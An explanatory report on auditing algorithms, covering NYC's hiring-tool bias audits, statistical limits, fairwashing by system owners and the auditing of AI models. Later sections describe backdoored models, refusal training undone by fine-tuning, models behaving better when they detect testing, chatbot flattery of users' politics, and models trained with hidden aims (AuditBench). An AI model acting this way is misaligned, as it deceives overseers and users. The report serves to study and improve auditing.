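The legal test measures whether someone had a real chance to disagree with the score, not how much the score influenced them. In the regulator's example of adequate involvement, a recruiter reads all the scores and answers, considers other material such as CVs, and then decides. That recruiter can still be anchored by the score, as people were in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues. The law would treat the recruiter as the decision-maker even if the score had settled every close case. Conversely, a manager who only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them might have rejected the same people after reading every word. The test is still useful, but an employer would need to compare decisions made with and without the score to find out what it changed.

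The regulator has asked employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to provide the safeguards. Tech Times (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations it thought were probably breaking the rules, and that they agreed to act on its recommendations. The regulator's consultation on new draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later that year, followed by a code of practice that the regulator is legally required to write.

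In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described UK law on AI as patchy and confused, and called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. The committee objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find and prevent harm. For example, an employer that buys a tool to score job applicants may not know how it works.

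### What New York's bias audit calculates

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, prohibits employers from using certain tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main calculation is simple. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest rate of any group:

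$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race, and by sex and race together. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published audit shows an impact ratio of 1, meaning the two groups' shares are equal. But if the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men and four are women, women are a quarter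 as likely as men to get an interview.

Neither calculation includes anything a recruiter does. Two employers might use the tool from the first example, which advances 50 men and 40 women. At one, the recruiter interviews everyone the tool advances. At the other, the recruiter interviews 30 of the men and 12 of the women, so the interview ratio is 0.4. Both employers would publish a ratio of 0.8. Even interview figures wouldn't reveal the tool's influence, because they don't show whom the recruiters would have interviewed without it.

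This omission is odd because the law applies only to tools that strongly influence decisions. The city's rules cover a tool if its output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

The employer decides whether the law applies to it. Suppose its policy gives the score a weight of 30% and the CV and the interview 35% each. On paper, the score is the least important factor and the law doesn't apply. But if recruiters interview only people with high scores, they reject everyone else on the score alone. An auditor would discover this by watching the recruiters, but the employer doesn't have to hire an auditor.

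### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance, about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

Wright and colleagues point out that these rates don't show how many employers broke the law. If researchers find no audit report or notice, the employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may be waiting for an auditor, may have sent its notice by email, or may have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website. It may also be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

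An employer may also have financial reasons not to publish an audit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one. If employers with bad results tend not to publish, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

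This may explain why the published figures were so favourable. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright's team collected were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but the same result would appear if employers had published only their good audits.

### Flaws in the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

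At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted in the 53% if even one is below 0.8. The two collections also covered different periods.

The larger problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the ones who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. In their example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 women out of 150. If it advanced them all, it advanced 90 out of 150. The selection rate for women, $r$, therefore lies somewhere in this range:

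$$\frac{40}{150} \le r \le \frac{90}{150}$$

Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so women could face serious discrimination or have an advantage, even though the published ratio is 0.8.

In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. It isn't possible to tell from the audits which figure is closer to the true share.

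Many audits also had little connection to hiring at the employer that published them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can rely on an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer. If one company interviewed everyone above a low score and another interviewed only the top few, the shared figures would not accurately describe hiring at either company.

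Auditors can use test data when there isn't enough real data, and about 16% of the reports did so. In some cases, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, which would make any tool look fair. A group's impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor compares that group with the one that did best, but 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

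The auditors knew about some of these weaknesses. Groves and colleagues interviewed firms that carry out the audits. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law allowed dishonest firms to pick favourable results or comply with its wording while defeating its purpose. Groves and colleagues also studied public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools covered.

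Access was difficult partly because the law places the duty on employers, most of whom rent the software from another company. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the supplier's training data or the workings of the software. The UK committee described much the same problem when it complained about developers passing on liability.

### The inspectors inspected

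New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, which is a weak method when candidates don't know that software has rejected them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The report also criticised how the department handled complaints and checked employers. A Comptroller's newsletter reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the department had particular trouble detecting violations by employers that neither disclosed their software nor posted an audit.

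RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. These are only possible violations because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, which makes non-compliance hard for the Comptroller to establish too. But the gap shows that the department missed signs that other officials could see. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city promised improvements. DCI sells these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.

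The city's tracking of its own AI use has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August on another review by the Comptroller, which found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly, or only that they are using more tools. An auditor could find out by visiting a few agencies and comparing the software on their computers with the tools they reported.

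Public audit offices are well placed to audit how algorithms influence human decisions because they can demand records and don't depend on the body they inspect for business. In New York, however, the Comptroller examined whether the department enforced a law about bias. Even if the department adopted every recommendation and every employer complied, this would produce more reports on how tools score people but no information about how recruiters use the scores.

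### Do mandatory audits only certify paperwork?

Some people have claimed that these audits prove far more than they do. Gerchick and colleagues report that when the law took effect, news outlets said it required companies to prove their hiring software was free of bias. One supplier claimed its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening. One auditor said that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

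A more basic objection is that an audit can approve a system whose purpose nobody has questioned. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how ill they were. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Switching to a closer measure of need would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

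An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately might have approved it. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors and who can contest its decisions. They propose adding these questions to existing checks such as the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights. For that assessment, the Act encourages organisations to consult the people affected, but only "where appropriate".

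The hospital case is a strong argument against narrow audits but a weaker one against auditing in general, since researchers found the problem by examining the system and comparing its scores with patients' health. The four questions also would not show whether doctors followed the scores. If doctors often overruled them, the harm to Black patients could have been smaller or larger than the scores suggest.

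The best argument for mandatory audits is that outsiders can check them. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and missing applicants because the law required employers to publish something. The UK regulator learned much more about how managers use scores, but it did so through voluntary conversations with employers it doesn't name, and nobody else can test its conclusions. Its findings also depend on employers continuing to talk to it.

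Gerchick and colleagues recommend changes to published audits, such as a central public collection, a standard format and a rule against replacing old reports with new ones. Employers had sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous one, erasing the earlier results. The changes would help researchers compare results across tools and years, and make it harder for an employer to hide a bad result.

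They would not make the audits measure influence, but a small addition could bring the audits closer to doing so. New York could require employers to publish how many low-scoring candidates a recruiter considered, and how many of those got an interview. If an employer received 5,000 low-scoring applications and its recruiters opened 40 of them, candidates would learn more about the score's influence from those figures than from any impact ratio. Employers might respond by having recruiters open every application briefly, so inspectors would also need to plant some strong applications with low scores and check whether recruiters noticed them.

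## What audits cannot establish

Better laws and more cooperative owners would remove some of the obstacles auditors face. But even an auditor with every legal power can miss a real influence, sometimes because there are too few decisions to examine.

### Too few decisions

When an auditor compares decisions made with and without advice, chance alone will produce some difference. Auditors usually limit false alarms by counting a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time (5% significance). They also want a good chance of noticing a real influence, and 80% is a common target (80% power). If decisions split about evenly between yes and no, the number of decisions needed in each group is approximately:

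$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the shift the auditor wants to detect, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. Halving the shift quadruples the number of decisions the auditor needs.

| Shift to detect | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | About 98 |
| 10 points | About 390 |
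| 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 1 point | About 39,200 |

The auditor needs fewer files when most decisions go the same way. If officers open an investigation in 10% of cases, detecting a 2-point shift takes about 3,500 files per group. An auditor who randomises officers instead of files needs more files, because one strict officer affects a whole batch of decisions. If each officer handles 50 files and decisions by the same officer have a correlation of only 0.02, the number of files needed roughly doubles.

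The Wisconsin bail trial was too small to show whether the score had a small effect on how often the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime. The share of cases with this error fell by about 1 percentage point when the judge saw the score. With about 945 cases in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 5 points in an outcome that occurs in 22% of cases.

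A large influence confined to a few cases is also hard to find. Suppose a program misjudges self-employed claimants, who make up 5% of a welfare office's files. Showing its advice raises investigations of these claimants by 20 percentage points and changes nothing else. The average shift across all files is then 1 point, and an auditor who samples from all of them needs about 39,200 in each group. An auditor who knows to sample only self-employed claimants' files needs about 98 in each group.

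Complaints, interviews with staff and the program's past errors can suggest where to look. If they don't, the auditor can divide the files into types beforehand and test each one. Testing 20 types at the usual 5% standard would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the auditor should use a stricter standard of 0.25% for each. The auditor would then need about 190 files per group for each type instead of 98, or about 3,700 per group overall. That is less than a tenth of 39,200, but the method works only if one of the types matches the cases where the influence occurs.

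An auditor who finds no influence on people's decisions should report the smallest shift the audit could reliably have detected. Otherwise, readers may conclude that the algorithm has no influence when the audit was too small to detect it.

### How much an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with only black-box access will miss important problems. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can rule out others.

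An audit that tests a model's responses can miss a backdoor. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a message contains a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. An auditor who tried 1,000 a second would need about three billion years to try them all.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for failures much more efficiently. The auditor can also train the model a little further to look for hidden abilities. Developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying ability, and a few new training examples can make that ability accessible again.

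Casper and colleagues also give an example closer to influence, in which an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Black-box tests can only compare examples of its replies. With white-box access, the auditor can train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal calculations. If the guesses are no better than chance, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a few hundred even-handed replies, but the second program may have failed because it was too simple. Accurate guesses wouldn't prove flattery either, since the chatbot's calculations can contain information about the user's politics that doesn't affect its replies.

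Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, rejects the argument against black-box auditing in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She says she uses all the historical data she can get, rather than made-up inputs, to see how a system treated real people. In her view, an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it should find the cause. An auditor paid to fix problems would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones that can be fixed.

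The disagreement is partly about what an audit is for. An auditor can estimate how often a lender rejects women from a large sample of past decisions, without seeing the code. Sampling can't establish the worst thing a chatbot could ever tell a user, because the worst case may not be in any sample. Questions about influence on ordinary decisions are mostly about how often something happens, which favours O'Neil. But her method depends on records, which a new system doesn't have.

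Both sides also have a professional interest in the answer. O'Neil's company does black-box audits, and several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and pointing out that the same black-box tests work on any kind of model.

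Casper and colleagues suggest preventing model leaks by letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's computers without copying the model, or by having them work in a secure room on the developer's premises. They compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Lin and colleagues propose that independent auditors confidentially review the hidden instructions in commercial chatbots before release and publish only whether the instructions met the standard.

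### Answers prepared for the auditor

Black-box audit results can be relied on to match how a system behaves in practice only if its owner gives auditors the same answers as everyone else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says this match is guaranteed, but an owner can show auditors a fair system while users get an unfair one, which is known as fairwashing.

Very little cheating may be enough. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum number of answers an owner would have to change:

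$$m \ge (d - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

A tool that should fail an audit can pass if its owner changes a few of the answers the auditor receives. Suppose the auditor submits test applications for 200 men and 200 women to a hiring tool and allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between their approval rates. The tool approves 110 men (55%) and 88 women (44%), so it should fail. If the owner reports two of the rejected women as approved, the tool appears to approve 45% of women and passes.

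The auditor can include check questions whose true answers are already known, perhaps because someone asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. But if 20 of the 400 questions are checks and the owner changes two answers at random, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of catching a change. If the owner had to change 40 answers, the chance would be almost 90%.

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to make dishonest owners change more answers. The owner has to answer many more questions than the auditor will use. A cryptographic technique then lets the auditor look up the answers it needs without the owner learning which ones they are, so the owner can't alter only those. This requires a regulator who can impose the procedure. It would also be harder to use with chatbots, because their answers vary even when the owner is honest.

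Another remedy is to compare the owner's answers with an independent source, such as what users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the owner knows the questions and the standard, an auditor with only one source can't detect the deception, however many questions they ask. The owner can return a set of answers that meets the standard.

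The second source can contain some errors. In a test on census data, the researchers guessed people's gender from their names with 94.2% accuracy. Cross-checking 127 cases, out of a budget of 750 queries, gave a 70% chance of detecting manipulation. Errors in the guesses alone would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks. If the owner had also altered 10% of the answers, their formula would predict about 19. The auditor has to get the 94.2% figure from a source other than the platform, or the owner could pass off altered answers as ordinary errors.

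*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) makes the related suggestion that the auditor know in advance what a likely set of answers looks like. It also notes that manipulation is easier when the platform sees all the questions before answering any. An auditor could therefore send the questions a few at a time.

Companies have been accused of similar behaviour outside the laboratory. According to a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used to find scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. Internal documents described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Meta told Reuters the removals were genuine enforcement. The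 deletions removed some scams, so both descriptions may be partly right. But a regulator who measured scams with those searches would have underestimated how many remained elsewhere.

A mismatch between data sources doesn't prove deception. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant differences between the data that TikTok gave them and what its public pages showed. Faulty software or dishonesty could cause such differences, and an auditor would need company records to determine which was responsible.

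Owners can also give false reasons for individual decisions. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. A lender's software could reject an applicant for being foreign, then build a second, harmless model that rejects the same applicant for having a low income. The lender then uses the second model to explain the decision. The applicant does have a low income and was rejected, so the explanation looks sound.

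If a lender falsely tells an applicant that it rejected them because of their income, someone would have to compare explanations to expose the lie, for instance by finding a person with the same income whom the lender accepted. Le Merrer and Trédan found that even a person who collects several explanations is unlikely to spot a contradiction in practical settings. They suggest that users pool their observations, or that researchers develop explanations that the algorithm's owner can prove are genuine.

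Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a lack of observed failures is therefore no longer strong evidence of safety.

### Hidden aims

An auditor may suspect that someone has trained a model to pursue a hidden aim. Researchers can study how well auditors find such aims by deliberately training models to have them. *AuditBench* (2026) tests AI auditors that use different tools to investigate models with hidden behaviours.

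The three most successful tools used only black-box access, with extra software to organise the queries. They found the hidden behaviour in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of cases, although from Casper's argument, one would expect tools for looking inside a model to do best. One of the three, prefilling, writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Simple sampling tools without the extra software succeeded about 35% of the time.

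White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models but made little difference in another. The way the researchers had trained the target model also affected the results. In one group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than an AI auditor without them, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. These results show that an auditor with more access won't necessarily find more, but not that internal access is useless, since better white-box tools may be developed.

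Even the best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of cases, so a clean audit leaves considerable doubt. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden aim, and an auditor detects 58% of them and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance that a model has a hidden aim from 10% to about 4.5%. Combining tools that miss different aims would lower it further. But nobody knows what share of models actually have hidden aims, and aims that arise accidentally in training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

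### The wrong target

An audit can correctly establish that a system meets its goal but fail to reveal that the goal is wrong. For example, the US hospital software described earlier predicted patients' costs instead of their needs (Obermeyer et al., *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019).

Suppose one patient has three chronic diseases but struggles to get appointments, and another has one disease and sees a doctor regularly. Each patient's care costs $5,000 a year. If a program predicts $5,000 for both, an auditor who compares its predictions with the bills will find no error. The auditor would have to compare the predictions with the patients' health to see that the sicker patient needs more help.

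An audit of influence can also be wrong if it judges decisions against the wrong target. In the welfare office example, the auditor judged officers' decisions against files with known correct answers. If a hospital's auditor uses cost to define the correct answer, the audit will count it as an error when a doctor rejects a low score and gets help for a sick but inexpensive patient. The auditor might then advise doctors to follow the software more closely, which would make the problem worse.

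*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect a lack of past treatment. Telling them to use their judgement would have helped little without that information. The paper also notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the bias may differ elsewhere.

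A checklist can at least make the auditor consider the choice of prediction target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Ragnedda and Ruiu go further and want the audit to record which alternatives the owner considered and what would happen without the software. They warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice is presented to the public as a technical target with an auditor's approval.

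An audit cannot establish which goal an algorithm should serve. A hospital that wants to save money and one that wants to treat the sickest patients could reasonably choose different targets. An auditor can test whether cost is a good measure of illness, but someone else has to decide whether to prioritize the sickest patients.

### Systems and users that change

An audit can go out of date when the owner updates the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Sometimes the owner changes it while researchers are still collecting data. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook in which the algorithm changed without notice.

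Developers also change the instructions they give a model. Lin and colleagues found that the average number of protective instructions in commercial system prompts more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. This is encouraging, but it means an audit of a 2024 prompt reveals little about the same product two years later. A redesigned screen can alter how people respond even when the model and its instructions stay the same.

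Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies include access to change logs and incident reports in their contracts. The owner could then repeat the audit after any significant change. But new staff or growing familiarity with the software can change its influence on decisions even when the software hasn't been updated, so the owner also needs regular checks.

Suppose a welfare office hides the software's advice on 390 files each quarter and compares them with 390 on which officers see it. If decisions split about evenly between two outcomes, the office has an 80% chance of detecting an influence of 10 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point increase in influence since the previous quarter, it needs twice as many files per quarter, because both quarters' estimates contain random error. Small, gradual changes may therefore go unnoticed for years unless the office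 combines the results of many quarters.

### Harms that nobody may cause

Auditors can't randomly assign people to a chatbot that might encourage them to harm themselves or give away their savings, so Google DeepMind's experiments used small bonuses and invented supplements. People may resist manipulation more strongly when their own savings or health are at risk. The experiments can show that a method of influence works on small decisions, but the auditor has to judge whether it would work on large ones.

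Even a permitted trial provides little evidence about rare harms. If 10,000 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 30,000 of 100 million users would be seriously harmed.

Auditors can instead study harm that has already happened. O'Neil's use of historical records is valuable here because it exposes nobody to a new risk. An auditor could compare complaints, hospital admissions or unusual bank transfers among users who received an update early and those who received it later. But people who suffered harm may never have reported it.

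Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that auditors sometimes have to invent harmful scenarios to see how a system responds, which can be psychologically taxing. Limiting auditors' exposure to this work protects them but also reduces how much they can test.

### Who audits the auditors

An audit's conclusions also depend on who conducts it. Park and colleagues cite research by Sasha Costanza-Chock and others arguing that an audit is credible only if someone evaluates auditors and holds them accountable. Owners often choose their own auditors, as employers do under New York's hiring law, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Casper and colleagues point to US financial auditing, where auditors must register with a public oversight board and follow legal rules on independence.

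Companies also influence what auditors can examine. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Auditors increasingly use AI, which can weaken their judgement. Park and colleagues asked 71 students to look for failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. The AI suggested messages to try, judged whether the chatbot had failed and drafted a report, but the students made the final decisions.

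| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of attempts that succeeded | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The AI's help seems to have made the students more productive. They also tried a wider range of approaches, and some said the suggestions gave them ideas they wouldn't have had. But the students decided which attempts had succeeded, so part of the increase could come from the AI persuading them to count harmless replies as successes. Experts could settle this by judging the same conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

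The students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said about working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". When the AI reported a failure, students recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time.

This 96% has the same weakness as the override rates in Spain and Catalonia, because nobody knows how often the students would have chosen the same type without seeing the AI's answer. The AI reported failures in 275 of 310 exchanges, but the students counted only 51 attempts as successful. They may have kept its labels while rejecting many of its verdicts, or counted only the failures they had been aiming for. Most of the students had no experience of this work, and professional auditors might have edited more of the drafts.

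Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI in online retail. One said that the job had changed from testing systems to managing the AI agents that test them. Another worried that AI-written tests would "converge upon averages" and miss unusual failures. If the auditing program and the system it tests come from the same model, they may share blind spots. An update to the auditing program can also make an unchanged system appear to improve or deteriorate, so the auditor has to record the versions of both.

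The controls for other decision-support systems should also work for auditors who use AI. An auditor could record a verdict before seeing the AI's, and a supervisor could plant wrong AI verdicts to see whether the auditor notices them.

The AI auditor must also be tested. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tests an AI auditor on medical prediction models, some with flaws that the researchers had planted. The auditor had only black-box access to the models. The researchers logged every query and looked for attempts to inspect the test software, since an auditor that found the planted flaws that way would not have shown that it could find real ones.
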